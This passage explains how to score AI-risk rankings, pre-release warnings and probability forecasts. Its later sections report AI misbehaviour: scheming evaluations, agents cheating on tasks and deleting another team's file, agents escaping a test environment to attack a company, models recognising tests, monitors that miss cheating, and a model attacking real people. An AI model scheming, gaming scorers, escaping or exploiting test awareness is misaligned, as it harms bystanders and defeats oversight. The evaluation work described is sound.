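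The fourth measure is a version of Kendall's tau that gives pairs unequal weights. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, favours weighting each item by 1/rank, so the first item has weight 1 and the second 1/2. A pair's weight is the sum of its two items' weights. Vigna adds them because multiplying would give a tiny weight to the worst kind of error, an exchange between the first and last items. Evaluator 1's four wrong pairs have a combined weight of 5.28, out of 19.03 for all pairs, so the weighted tau is 1 − 2 × 5.28/19.03, or 0.44. Evaluator 2 still scores slightly below zero.

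Squaring the ranks makes the weights fall faster and puts Evaluator 2 ahead, but that result depends on which ranking sets the weights. The table uses the actual ranks, which makes sense when we treat what happened as the reference. Vigna's method for rankings with no reference is to calculate the score once with each ranking's weights and take the average. With squared ranks, that gives 0.43 for Evaluator 1 and 0.41 for Evaluator 2, which puts Evaluator 1 ahead.

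Vigna tested different weights on about four million Wikipedia pages, comparing a ranking by number of incoming links with one by PageRank, which also considers how important the linking pages are. The two top-20 lists were nearly the same, but plain tau was only 0.75 because the order of obscure pages was noisy. Logarithmic weights, which fall slowly with rank, barely changed this (0.76). Weights of 1/rank raised it to 0.95, and weights of 1/rank² raised it to 1.00, but by then most of the rankings tested were indistinguishable on this measure. This is a good argument for 1/rank weights on very long lists, but a much weaker one for a list of eight capabilities, which has no long tail of obscure items to outweigh the top.

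*Weighting by Tying* (2023) reviews half a dozen more approaches to weighted rank correlation. With so many available, it is especially important to fix both the measure and its parameter in advance. If nobody did, the scorer should publish results for a range of parameter values and say at which ones the winner changes.

### When only the dangerous items are known

Events often don't produce a full ordering. Investigators may be able to say that three models out of forty proved dangerous but not how the other thirty-seven rank. In *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a measure according to whether each side of the comparison is a ranking or an unordered set. For a predicted ranking and a set of dangerous items, they offer rank-biased precision, which gives position k in the evaluator's list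 a weight of (1 − p)p^(k−1) and adds up the weights of the positions that hold dangerous items.

Suppose we count a capability as dangerous if it did at least $100 million of harm, so that A and B are the two dangerous ones. With p at 0.5, the first position is worth 0.5 and each later position is worth half the one before it. Evaluator 1 ranked B first and A fifth, which scores 0.53. Evaluator 2 ranked A first and B eighth, which scores 0.50. The best possible score is 0.75. The evaluators now look about equally good, because each put one of the two dangerous capabilities first.

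Rank-biased precision also shows how much a score depends on unresolved outcomes. Moffat and colleagues calculate a lower score that counts only items known to belong in the set, and an upper score that also counts the unknown ones as if they belonged. If investigators were still working out how much damage A had done, Evaluator 1 would score between 0.50 and 0.54 and Evaluator 2 between 0.00 and 0.51, so it would be too early to say anything useful about Evaluator 2.

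### The objection that one event decides everything

Weighting by harm is appealing because the reason for ranking dangers is to prevent harm. Evaluator 1 correctly put F above G, but that would have mattered little to a government that guarded against the evaluator's first choice and was left exposed to 97% of the damage.

Defenders of Evaluator 1 can reply that this verdict rests on a single event. Without A, Evaluator 1 ranks the other seven capabilities perfectly, with a tau of 1, and Evaluator 2 ranks them in exactly the reverse order, with a tau of −1. Evaluator 1's first choice then accounts for 84% of the remaining harm and Evaluator 2's for 0.1%.

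Evaluator 2 may also have been lucky. A random ordering of the eight capabilities would put A first one time in eight. It would match or beat Evaluator 1's tau only about one time in 140, since just 285 of the 40,320 possible orderings have four or fewer discordant pairs. The evidence of knowledge rather than luck is therefore much stronger for Evaluator 1.

This doesn't justify ignoring A. Perhaps Evaluator 2 understood how A would cause harm and paid little attention to capabilities that would cost a few million dollars. A written explanation from before the event would help settle this, as would more rankings. If Evaluator 2 ranked a new set of eight capabilities each year and picked out the most harmful one in three years out of four, the probability of doing at least that well by chance would be about 1 in 140, the same as for Evaluator 1's tau.

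The two sides are partly answering different questions. Evaluator 2's list would have been more useful, because anyone who acted on its first entry would have avoided most of the harm. But judging only from these two lists, Evaluator 1 would probably be the safer choice to rank next year's capabilities.

### Matching the measure to the decision

The measure should match how someone will use the ranking. If a government can afford to guard against only two capabilities, it should score a ranking by the share of total harm that came from the two capabilities ranked highest. The budget then determines how many capabilities to count, so a scorer can't change that number to favour a particular ranking.

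Discounted cumulative gain suits a safety team that works down the whole list but spends less time on each item than on the one before. The gain should be whatever the team is trying to reduce, which will usually be actual harm. A severity level is a sensible gain only if the team would care as much about $300 million of damage as about $10 billion. The discount should roughly match how the team's effort declines down the list.

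Rank-biased overlap is most useful when lists contain different items. Two institutes might each publish a top ten with only six risks in common, and the ordinary formulas for rho and tau can't handle the other eight risks. The value of p should depend on how far down the list its readers get. If a minister acts on the first two items, p should be about 0.5. A p of 0.9 would be too high for a list of eight, because it corresponds to reading ten items on average.

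Rho and tau are better for judging whether an evaluator understands what makes capabilities dangerous in general. They suit a laboratory deciding whether to keep using a testing method, because every pair of capabilities affects the score. Tau is easier to explain, but rho makes more sense if one badly misplaced item would cause more trouble than several slightly misplaced ones. Weighted tau is a compromise for an organisation that divides its budget using the whole ranking but would lose most from errors near the top.

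### Differences too small to count

All these measures can penalise an evaluator for an ordering they never meant seriously, such as the order of the nearly equal ratings at the top of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

Top-weighted measures make this problem worse. Suppose a scorer broke the three-way tie arbitrarily, and events then matched the panel's order for all 24 risks except the top five, which came out in reverse. Those five ratings were within 0.05 of one another, so the panel would have done about as well as anyone could reasonably expect. Plain tau would be 0.93, but weighted tau with 1/rank would be 0.79, and rank-biased overlap with p at 0.5 would be 0.15.

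A scorer can avoid this by setting a margin before the outcomes are known and treating any two ratings within that margin of each other as a tie. The margin should reflect how much the ratings would vary if the evaluator asked a different group of experts.

Treating close ratings as ties is easy with tau, which compares one pair of items at a time, but harder with rho, which needs a single rank for every item. With a margin of 0.04, ratings of 3.49 and 3.47 would tie, and so would 3.47 and 3.44, but 3.49 and 3.44 would not. No set of ranks can represent all three results.

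The actual harm may be uncertain too. Suppose investigators' estimates for the eight capabilities are too rough to rank two capabilities whose harms differ by less than a factor of three. The investigators can't rank D against E, E against F, F against G, or G against H. If the scorer leaves out these four pairs, Evaluator 1's tau falls from 0.71 to 0.67 because all four had counted as correct. Evaluator 2's tau rises from −0.50 to −0.42.

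A margin can also be so wide that only a handful of pairs remain, and then almost no ranking can fail. The scorer should therefore report how many pairs counted, as well as the score.

### How much agreement chance produces

Even a random ranking will sometimes agree fairly well with what happened, especially if it is short. Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, show how to calculate how much tau varies by chance. Go through a random ordering from the top and count, for each item, how many of the items above it should have been below it. For the item in position j, this count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to j − 1, and it doesn't depend on the counts for other items. Adding up the variances of these counts gives the variance of the number of discordant pairs. Rescaling that gives the variance of tau:

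Var(τ) = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.15 for 24 items and 0.29 for eight. A tau of 0.3 is therefore about two standard deviations above zero for a list as long as the Delphi study's, which is reasonable evidence that the ranking was better than random. For eight items, it is only about one standard deviation above zero, and a random ranking would score at least that high fairly often. For lists of ten items or fewer, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics recommends special tables instead of the normal approximation.

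These figures apply only to a ranking unrelated to the outcome, so they can't be used to judge whether one skilled evaluator did better than another. If an evaluator's ranking comes from a survey, the scorer can estimate part of the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the experts with replacement and recalculating the ranking and its score each time. Saeri and colleagues used this method for the intervals around their estimates. If two panels' scores overlap heavily across the repetitions, their order is weak evidence that one panel did better than the other.

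But resampling experts can't show how differently events might have turned out. A single arrest or a well-timed software update could have limited A's harm to $50 million. B would then have been the most harmful capability, and Evaluator 1's tau would have risen to 0.79.

### Scoring only the items already judged dangerous

Scorers sometimes look only at the most dangerous items, because evaluators test those most thoroughly and investigators have better records of what those items did. This tends to lower the correlation even if the evaluator is skilled, because similar items are harder to put in order than very different ones. Statisticians call this problem restricted range.

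In our example, Evaluator 1's top five are also the five capabilities that did the most harm. If a scorer keeps only those five, Evaluator 1's tau falls from 0.71 to 0.20 and rho falls from 0.76 to 0, because correctly placing all five above F, G and H no longer counts. Evaluator 2's tau rises from −0.50 to −0.20 and rho rises from −0.33 to 0, which equals Evaluator 1's rho.

The same thing happens on a much larger scale in Vigna's Wikipedia data. Tau between the rankings by incoming links and by PageRank was 0.75 across all pages, but only 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links. Those pages are at the bottom of the ranking instead of the top, but the cause is similar, since there is little real difference between them.

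For a more typical case, suppose an institute's danger ratings and the eventual harm are both normally distributed on suitable scales, with an ordinary correlation of 0.7. If the institute follows up only the quarter of models it rated most dangerous, the correlation among those models will be about 0.43. A critic who saw only the follow-up results would greatly underestimate how informative the ratings were.

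The best remedy is to find out what happened to the items that the evaluator ranked low, or at least to a random sample of them. This may also reveal dangerous models that the evaluator missed. If that isn't possible, the scorer should compare evaluators only on the same set of items. An institute that ranks only the leading companies' newest models has a harder job than one that ranks everything from those models down to spelling checkers, so it may have a lower tau even if it judges danger better.

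## Testing whether pre-release evaluations gave warning

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs a yes or no, which a ranking doesn't provide. The developer can get that answer by setting a threshold on a danger score, such as the share of hacking tasks the model completed. A score at or above the threshold counts as a warning, and a lower one as an all-clear. After release, a scorer can sort the models into hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives, the four categories that weather forecasters use.

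### Misses, false alarms and what they cost

The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that the test failed to flag, misses / (hits + misses). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless models that it flagged, false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives). Precision is the share of warnings that were right, hits / (hits + false alarms).

Suppose 100 models come out and 10 prove dangerous. An evaluator can choose between two tests, each with a high or a low threshold. The last two columns give the weighted total of errors, first with a miss counting the same as a false alarm and then with a miss counting 10 times as much.

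| Rule | Misses (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Precision | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, high threshold | 4 | 5 | 55% | 9 | 45 |
| Test A, low threshold | 2 | 40 | 17% | 42 | 60 |
| Test B, high threshold | 7 | 4 | 43% | 11 | 74 |
| Test B, low threshold | 1 | 20 | 31% | 21 | 30 |
| Never warn | 10 | 0 | – | 10 | 100 |
| Always warn | 0 | 90 | 10% | 90 | 90 |

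At its low threshold, Test B has a false alarm rate of 22% (20 of 90 harmless models), but 69% of its warnings are false (20 of 29). Mistaking the second figure for the first would make the false alarm rate look about three times as high as it is. Precision also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would give 9 correct warnings and 220 false ones. Its precision would fall from 31% to 4%, even with the same miss rate and false alarm rate.

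Lowering a threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous model scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for random guessing. Calculated from only the two thresholds in the table, the area is 0.79 for Test A and 0.85 for Test B.

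Test B therefore looks better overall, but the ROC area takes no account of what errors cost. A cost-weighted loss does:

Loss = c × misses + false alarms

Here c is the number of false alarms that would do as much damage as one miss. When c is 1, Test A is better, with a loss of 9, and Test B is worse at either threshold than never warning. When c is 10, Test B is better, with a loss of 30, while Test A's lowest loss is 45. The two tests have equal losses when c is 5.

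Whoever bears the consequences of the errors should set c, and the evaluator should know it before choosing a threshold. If an institute chose Test A because its government asked it to treat both errors alike, a critic who later set c at 10 would think the institute had been careless.

Some popular scores, such as F1, reward an evaluator for warning about everything. F1 combines precision and the hit rate into one number. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines F1 on R-Judge, a benchmark in which AI models judge whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. About 53% of the 571 records are unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time earns an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models compared scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Answering "unsafe" every time earns only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and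 the share of safe records correctly cleared.

### Apollo Research's test of its own early warnings

A warning is most useful if it comes before a model is dangerous. Evaluators therefore look for precursors, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that this works only if the gap between the two is long enough. If the gap is short, the dangerous ability may arrive before the next scheduled test. A single advance could also produce both abilities at once.

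Testers can also fail to bring out an ability that a model already has. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a hacking benchmark. With better supporting tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. If the threshold for a warning had been 50%, only the results with better tools would have triggered one.

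Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes a back-test, which checks an old method of prediction against later results. The back-test concerned scheming, in which an AI system deceives or undermines its developers or users to pursue a goal. In May 2024, Apollo built precursor tests for two abilities it thought scheming required: reasoning about oneself during a task and keeping track of what someone else knows. In December 2024, it published direct tests of scheming. Both sets had easy, medium and hard versions, and the easier versions gave the model more help.

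For the back-test, Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each evaluation and recorded how often they succeeded. It then paired each of 10 thresholds on the precursor tests with each of 10 on the scheming tests, making 100 pairs at each level of difficulty. A miss was a model that stayed below the precursor threshold but exceeded the scheming threshold. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that a miss was nearly impossible. Many of the more useful pairs produced misses, and Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

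Even a pair with no errors would have been weak evidence, because with 100 pairs to choose from and only 22 models, some pairs will look good by luck. An evaluator who found an error-free pair would still need to test it on models that weren't used to choose it.

Apollo also checked how well a straight line could predict scheming scores from precursor scores. R-squared, the share of the variation in scheming scores that the line accounts for, was low. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful predictors, but the hard ones were either no help or misleading. Apollo's explanation is that the hard tests often depended on one unusual insight, so even very capable models scored zero, and a low score was weak evidence about a model's other abilities.

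The precursor tests may give no more warning than a general index of model ability, because their scores had a correlation of 0.82 with that index. Scores on the scheming tests had a correlation of only 0.41 with it, just short of the about 0.42 needed for statistical significance with 22 models. Apollo suggests that the scheming tests partly measured whether models were inclined to scheme, as well as whether they could.

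Apollo called the work a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warned against drawing broad conclusions from a small set of tests. It considered both sets flawed and accepted that other precursor tests might do better. The study also used another test as the outcome, so it can't show whether either set predicted harm. Because Apollo compared scores across the same 22 models, it didn't directly measure how many months of warning an evaluator would have had. Apollo mainly advised testing for the dangerous ability itself wherever possible.

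### Predicting misbehaviour from public conversations

OpenAI could use an outcome closer to real life, the rate at which its models misbehaved with users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* whether outsiders could predict those rates without the company's private records. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024.

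They took about 100,000 of these conversations and had each of five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply. Another model then checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. The share of replies showing each kind was the predicted rate of that misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The researchers estimated the actual rate from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

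Some kinds of misbehaviour were thousands of times more common than others, so Sheahan and Carroll measured errors as ratios. A prediction of 10 replies in 100,000 is off by a factor of three if the true figure is 30. The average error was between threefold and fourfold, depending on the models and categories included, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65. Within each kind of misbehaviour, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the models averaged 0.57.

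This is accurate enough to separate common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, but not to decide cases near a threshold. Suppose a company would delay a release if more than 20 replies in 100,000 were deceptive, and the prediction is 10. If the prediction can be off by up to a factor of 11 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 110.

For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, so it provides little evidence of how a model behaves during hours of independent work.

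The close match elsewhere could also be misleading, because the same model judged both the predictions and the outcomes. If it consistently missed some behaviour, both rates would be too low but could still agree.

A companion study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), used OpenAI's own recent conversations instead of public ones. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated their method after the model's release. Across several releases, when the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's traditional tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

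That comparison resembles a hit rate because it includes only changes that turned out to be large. It leaves out cases where the simulation predicted a large change and little happened. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model pointlessly uses web search as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, which would have been a miss with a warning threshold of 10.

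Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. They could compare the resulting order for 11 of those models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates difficult situations to look for serious misbehaviour. The two orders agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that this is because Petri's overall score also depends largely on ordinary failings, such as making things up. That is a more cautious explanation than the other possibility, that ordinary conversations show how models behave when the stakes are high.

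To learn whether a test gave warning, a scorer needs outcomes from outside the tests, because agreement between two tests can't show which of these explanations is right. Tests also don't always agree. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks on 13 open models and found stronger agreement for concrete harms such as fraud than for privacy or hate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites medical research in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use.

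### A current ranking that events could test

A scorer could check a ranking in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* this way. The security company launched the tracker in December 2026, and the ranking orders 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks when working as agents. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that fools the scoring system or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

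These are nine of the 20 scores:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. It would be fair to mark Gray Swan down if Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed places in real use, but not if Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon did.

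The ranking covers only one danger. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, which measures whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent.

Testing the ranking would require a random sample of each model's real tasks, including tasks that nobody complained about, so incident reports wouldn't be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer. Ranking companies by that incident would put OpenAI near the bottom, but the models with the lowest cheating rates in the tracker are ones OpenAI released months later. The records therefore have to identify the exact version of each model.

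The samples would also have to be large. Suppose cheating is ten times rarer in real use than in the tests, so that Astra cheats in 0.08% of tasks and Opus 5.5 in 0.41%. A scorer would need roughly 3,500 tasks from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If companies give a cheap model simple jobs and an expensive one difficult jobs, the expensive model may cheat more often because its jobs are harder. The scorer should also compare models on similar tasks, or at least record the type of each task.

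Finally, the measured rate of cheating depends on how much of it is detected. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions. AISI estimated how much cheating the monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had already identified as cheating, and it treats the cheating rates found with the monitor as lower bounds. A scorer would need such an estimate for every model. If two models each cheat in 2% of tasks, but the monitor detects 80% of one model's cheating and 40% of the other's, the second will appear to cheat half as often.

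### Models that recognise the test

Comparisons between tests and real use assume that a model behaves similarly in both. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

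Suppose one model cheats in 10% of real tasks but only 1% of tests, because it recognises the tests. Another cheats in 4% of both. The tests rank the models in the wrong order, and a warning threshold of 3% flags only the safer one. If recognition lowered every model's score by the same proportion, the tests would still rank the models correctly, but a threshold based on older models would be too high.

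A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined its models' internal workings. In 43% of the audit's transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic published little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

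Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Dismissing every such case as a false alarm would be too harsh on the evaluators who reported it.

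Testers can make models less likely to recognize a test by using real conversations. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones, and far less often than in traditional tests. Splitting the results of a traditional test by whether the model suspected it was being tested is less promising. If the model raised the possibility in 96% of 500 runs, only about 20 runs would remain, and it might have suspected a test in some of those without writing it down.

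## Scoring probabilities

Unlike a yes-or-no warning, a probability shows how sure the evaluator was. Scoring it requires a rule that turns each probability and its outcome into a number. The rule can affect the forecasts themselves, because forecasters who know it may adjust their answers to get a better score.

### Rules that reward honest answers

Let p be the probability a forecaster reports and q the probability they really believe. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule S(p, x) sets a penalty for each combination, so the forecaster's expected penalty is:

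E(p) = q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)

A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief q, no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition for rewards, where higher is better. Both conventions are in use, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out, so readers need to check whether a higher published score is better or worse. The scores below are penalties unless stated otherwise.

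The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − x)². A short calculation proves that it is strictly proper:

E(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= q − 2pq + p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only if p = q, so any dishonest report raises the expected penalty. Some researchers add the squared errors for the event and for its absence, which doubles every score. A forecast of 50% then scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

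The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. That is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The slope of the expected penalty is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at p = q. Of the two best-known public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

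The two rules differ most when something happens that the forecaster thought very unlikely:

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

### Rules that reward something else

The hit rate, the share of dangerous models that an evaluator flagged, is an improper scoring rule. Suppose any forecast of at least 50% counts as a flag. An evaluator who believes a model has a 5% chance of proving dangerous can only gain by reporting 100%, because false alarms don't lower the hit rate.

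People also use "hit rate" for the share of all calls that were right. This version is harder to exploit. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score but other reports can tie with it. An evaluator who believes an event has a 5% chance gets the same score for reporting 0%, 5% or 49%. If every danger on a list has a chance below 50%, nobody can expect to do better than an evaluator who always says "no". Paleka and colleagues accept this measure as a sanity check but never as the main score for yes-or-no questions.

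Absolute error, the distance between p and x, looks almost the same as the Brier score but encourages exaggeration. An evaluator who believes the probability is 30% has an expected error of 0.42 if they report 30% and 0.30 if they report 0%. The report with the lowest expected error is always 0% or 100%, unless the evaluator believes the probability is exactly 50%.

Earthquake researchers have used an improper rule, the parimutuel gambling score, in real comparisons of forecasts. It treats forecasters as gamblers sharing a pot, so each one's reward depends on what the others said. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that the score is improper with three or more forecasters, because it favours anyone who differs from the average in the direction of the true probability, even if they overshoot it. Suppose a model has a 10%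 chance of causing a major incident, and three evaluators say 10%, 30% and 0%. The average is 13.3%, which is too high. By the paper's formula, the evaluator who said 0% has an expected reward of 0.038, four times that of the evaluator who was exactly right.

A contest can also undermine a proper scoring rule. If only first place matters, a forecaster may do better by betting on one bold view of how the year will go and answering every related question to match. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning. A leaderboard could give evaluators the same incentive, especially if funding or publicity goes to whoever comes top.

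### Ordered levels of harm

Some forecasts spread probability over several levels, as the Delphi panellists did when they divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Suppose one evaluator puts 60% on level 3, another puts 60% on level 1, and each puts 10% on every other level. If the harm turns out to be severe (level 4), the first evaluator was clearly closer, but both get the same scores. The log score is 2.30 for both, because it uses only the 10% they gave to level 4, and the Brier score, summed over the five levels, is 1.20 for both.

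The ranked probability score takes the order of the levels into account. With K levels, it is:

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)², for k from 1 to K − 1

F_k is the probability the evaluator gave to harm at level k or below, and O_k is 1 if the harm was at level k or below and 0 otherwise. The first evaluator's values of F are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The values of O are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.01, or 0.70. The second evaluator's values of F are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which give a score of 1.50.

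Each term is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as "Was the harm substantial or less?" Honest probabilities minimize the expected value of every term, and therefore of the total. For a quantity such as dollars of damage, the continuous ranked probability score adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* explains.

The basic formula gives the step from negligible to minor harm as much weight as the step from severe to catastrophic. A scorer who cares more about catastrophes can, for example, multiply the last term by ten. The score stays proper as long as the scorer fixes the weights beforehand.

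### What makes up a Brier score

A single average can't show why a forecaster did badly. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group k has n_k forecasts with probability p_k, and the event happened in a share o_k of them. N is the total number of forecasts and ō is the overall share of events that happened. Then:

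Brier = (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first part penalizes poor calibration. The second rewards discrimination and grows as the groups' outcomes differ more from one another. The third depends only on how common the events were (the base rate), so it is the same for everyone who answered those questions.

Two earlier examples show what the split adds. In one, two evaluators ranked ten models perfectly but gave probabilities far too low or far too high. In the other, two people forecast the papal election.

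| Forecasts | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, probabilities too low | 0.271 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.271 |
| Ten models, probabilities too high | 0.567 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.567 |
| Cardinals, 1% each | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Cardinals, five front-runners | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

Both evaluators of the ten models have perfect discrimination, so their entire penalty comes from calibration, but they still score worse than someone who gave every model 30% and scored 0.210. With the cardinals, the forecaster who picked out front-runners gains more from discrimination than they lose on calibration.

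The split is unreliable when the groups are small. If an evaluator never states the same probability twice, every group contains one outcome, and discrimination looks perfect whatever the evaluator knew. Scorers usually group nearby probabilities to avoid this, but the three parts then add up only approximately.

The base-rate term makes it unfair to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. A forecaster who knows only the base rate scores about 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10, which is better. If the rare events are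 the catastrophes, the first forecaster may deserve the better score.

Researchers often correct for this with a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when based on a proper score. But for the Brier skill score, the benefit of a dishonest report becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

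### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey reported in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) shows how much can depend on a single question. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers recruited people through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks, and every question was optional.

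The respondents were not representative of AI experts. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. A few respondents had strong forecasting records. Half of all respondents expected AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

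Besides test scores, company revenue and public concern, the survey asked about the risk levels in OpenAI's 2023 safety framework. For each of four areas, respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher pre-safeguard risk level by the end of 2025.

| Area | Rise | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose | 0.160 | 0.511 |
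| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Rose | 0.490 | 1.204 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose | 0.123 | 0.431 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | – | – |

Over the three resolved questions, the median forecast averaged 0.258 on the Brier score and 0.715 on the log score. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250 and 0.693, which is better on both rules.

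The result depends on how persuasion is scored. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the organisers left the question unresolved. But OpenAI never reported a high level for persuasion, and a scorer could reasonably count that as "did not rise". The median forecast of 40% would then score 0.160 and 0.511 on that question. Its averages over all four questions would be 0.233 and 0.664, and it would then beat a constant 50% on both rules.

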